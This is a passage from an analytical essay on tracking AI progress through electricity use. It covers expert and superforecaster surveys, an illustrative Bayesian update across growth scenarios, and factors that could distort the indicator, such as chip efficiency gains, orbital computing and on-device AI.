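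Kokotajlo prefers to describe a takeoff by conditions such as whether smaller failures give warning, how worried people are, and whether AI progress is spread among many projects or concentrated in a few. Physical data can help assess the last condition because they show who owns large amounts of computing power, though often not who uses it.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the share of US electricity used to train and run AI. This share includes the electricity used by specialized AI servers, whatever the application. Participants saw an estimate of 1.0% for 2024. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports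 their answers from August and September 2025.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Median superforecaster | 3% | 6% | 10% |

The median expert therefore expected AI's share to grow by 59% a year until 2027, by 21% a year from then until 2030, and by less than 6% a year after that. Opinions varied widely, and a quarter of the experts expected the share to exceed 20% by 2040. Participants with high forecasts pointed to huge investments and competition with China. Those with low forecasts mentioned shortages of equipment and permits, more efficient models, and a possible bubble.

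The panel expected much slower growth than current trends imply. If US AI data centers had 100 GW of capacity in 2030 and used 70% of it, they would consume 613 TWh. That is 14% of current US generation, or 12% if generation had grown to 5,000 TWh, the level the panel expected in 2040. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports EPRI's February 2026 projection that data centers of all kinds would use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030. AI-focused sites now use about 40% of US data center electricity. At that share, they would use 4–7% of US electricity in 2030, so the panel's 7% requires either rapid growth in data centers overall or a larger share for AI.

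Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a later survey about the world's hyperscale data centers, those with at least 100 MW. The median expert expected their total capacity to reach 92 GW by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 GW and the public 83 GW. The experts' forecast is an increase of 56 GW in six years, or about 9 GW a year, though the AI chips sold in 2025 alone needed about 15 GW.

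On the forecasting site Metaculus, 94 people answering *In which year will AI infrastructure account for 10% or more* gave an 86% chance that AI wouldn't use 10% of the world's electricity before 2031. AI-focused data centers used about 0.5% in 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 10% in 2030, and if it grew by 50% a year, in 2033. So the forecasters thought the share would probably stop doubling within a few years.

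None of the electricity forecasts can be scored yet, because the earliest is for 2027. The scores may also be disputed, because estimates differ by method. The IEA's estimate for AI-focused sites in 2025 was about 1.4 times the estimate based on chip sales, and a gap that large in 2027 could make the share 4% by one method and 5.5% by the other. To score the forecasts, the institute plans to rely on credible reports from bodies such as the EIA and the IEA or, if there are none, on at least three experts.

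Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about AI's capabilities. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* covers 38 questions on various risks that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best model would score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year a model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before that survey ended, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

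The known errors in physical forecasts are also underestimates, but smaller ones. S&P Global's forecast for 2025, for example, was an 11% underestimate. Software can improve in weeks, but companies can't add gigawatts that quickly, so the electricity forecasts may turn out more accurate than the programming forecasts.

### Updating on one year of evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a measurement should change someone's mind. The rule multiplies the starting probability of each future by the chance of seeing the measurement if that future were true, then divides each product by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

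All the probabilities below are illustrative. Survey results are an unreliable source for the starting probabilities. For example, some reports said experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts were predicting what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

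Suppose AI's electricity use grows by 50% in a year, within a band of 25% to 75%, and utilization falls from 70% to just under 60%. Capacity must then have grown by at least 75%. AI companies also report their revenue.

| Future | Starting probability | Chance of electricity growth of 25–75% | Chance that utilization then falls below 60% | Chance that revenue then at least doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
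| Continued scaling | 45% | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Overbuilding | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slow adoption | 20% | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Software alone | 10% | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Industrial explosion | 5% | 30% | 5% | 80% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier readings. Electricity use is capacity multiplied by utilization, so treating the readings as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

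For continued scaling, the first step gives 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The products for all five futures add up to 0.535, and 0.27 ÷ 0.535 is about 50%. The next table gives the rounded results for the other futures.

| Future | Start | After electricity | After utilization | If revenue doubles | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | 45% | 50% | 18% | 35% | 8% |
| Overbuilding | 20% | 19% | 33% | 46% | 25% |
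| Slow adoption | 20% | 19% | 46% | 13% | 64% |
| Software alone | 10% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Industrial explosion | 5% | 3% | Under 1% | 1% | Under 1% |

Electricity growth alone barely helps tell the futures apart, because 50% growth is plausible in nearly all of them. Adding utilization separates continued scaling from the two futures with idle chips (overbuilding and slow adoption), but revenue is better for telling those two apart. Idle chips suggest overbuilding if the companies' sales are doubling, and slow adoption if sales are weak.

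Low electricity growth is more informative but easier to misread. Suppose AI's electricity use had grown by only 10% while utilization stayed high and revenue doubled.

| Future | Chance of electricity growth below 25% | Probability after electricity | Chance of high utilization and doubled revenue | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | 10% | 20% | 40% | 38% |
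| Overbuilding | 30% | 26% | 5% | 6% |
| Slow adoption | 40% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Software alone | 40% | 18% | 60% | 50% |
| Industrial explosion | 5% | 1% | 70% | 4% |

Based on the electricity measure alone, AI seems to be stalling, with a combined probability of 61% for overbuilding and slow adoption. Adding the other two measures makes rapid software progress the most likely future. Continued scaling still has a 38% probability, because a shortage of electrical transformers or turbines could also hold back electricity use while keeping chips busy. An analyst could check for such a shortage by looking for finished buildings that were waiting for power.

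The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 is closer to the first example, except that more of the chips seem to have been in use. AI-focused sites used 50% more electricity, model providers' revenue rose fivefold, and rising rental prices suggested that few chips were idle. Using the first example's figures, the probabilities would be 72% for continued scaling, 11% for software alone, 11% for overbuilding, 5% for an industrial explosion and 1% for slow adoption.

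The 1% for slow adoption is too low. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI companies' sales can double while most organizations barely change how they work. Raising the chance of doubled revenue under slow adoption from 10% to 40% would raise the probability of slow adoption to 5%. The evidence also does little to distinguish continued scaling from software progress. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to track how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of capability, and how much of AI companies' computing goes to research.

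Another mistake would be to repeat the update every year as if each year brought new evidence. A boom that ends in a slump has several good years first, so those years are only weak evidence against overbuilding.

### What could break the indicator

A sudden improvement in chips could make healthy growth look like a slump. If computing per watt tripled in one year instead of rising about 1.4-fold, AI computing could triple again without any extra power. In the 2010s, efficiency gains kept most of the growth in computing from showing up in power use, and CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* expects further sudden gains like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

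Companies might use better chips to run more computing, as some members of the expert panel argued. If they didn't, the change would be visible in chip sales measured in H100-equivalents, which would keep growing while electricity use stayed flat. Training spread across many sites, which CSIS also expects, is harder to detect with a database of large campuses. Total electricity use would be similar, but more of it could be at sites too small to be included.

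National electricity statistics would not include computing in orbit. The analyst Jeff Pu forecasts that SpaceX could have 5 GW of it by 2028, but EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* shows that his own assumptions of about 10,000 racks averaging 280 kW each give only 2.8 GW, or up to 4 GW at peak. The research newsletter FUNDA considers roughly 1 GW by the end of 2028 an optimistic case. SpaceX hasn't announced a target, and it says in its prospectus that nobody has proven orbital AI computing at commercial scale. The company had 1.7 GW of computing capacity on the ground at the end of September 2026.

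Missing even 5 GW of orbital computing would be a small error for now. AI chips needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If that doubled each year, they would need 240 GW by the end of 2028, and 5 GW would be about 2% of the total. Orbital computing would also be hard to hide. At 25% efficiency, 1 GW of solar panels in orbit would cover about 3 square kilometers, and outsiders can count the launches. The chips would presumably come from the same factories as those on the ground, so counts of chip sales would still include them.

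AI that runs on phones and laptops would be harder to see, because its electricity is part of ordinary household use. But the amount of electricity is limited. If five billion phones each used a full 15 watt-hour battery charge on AI every day, they would consume 27 TWh a year, compared with the 100 to 155 TWh that AI computing probably used in 2025. Large models such as Kimi K2.6 also don't fit in a phone's memory.

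Personal devices are therefore more likely to take over short, simple requests than long agent tasks. Data center electricity use would still reflect most of the heavy computing, but it could fail to show a large increase in how many people use AI and how often. Chip factory data wouldn't show that increase either, because a wafer count doesn't measure what people run on their phones.
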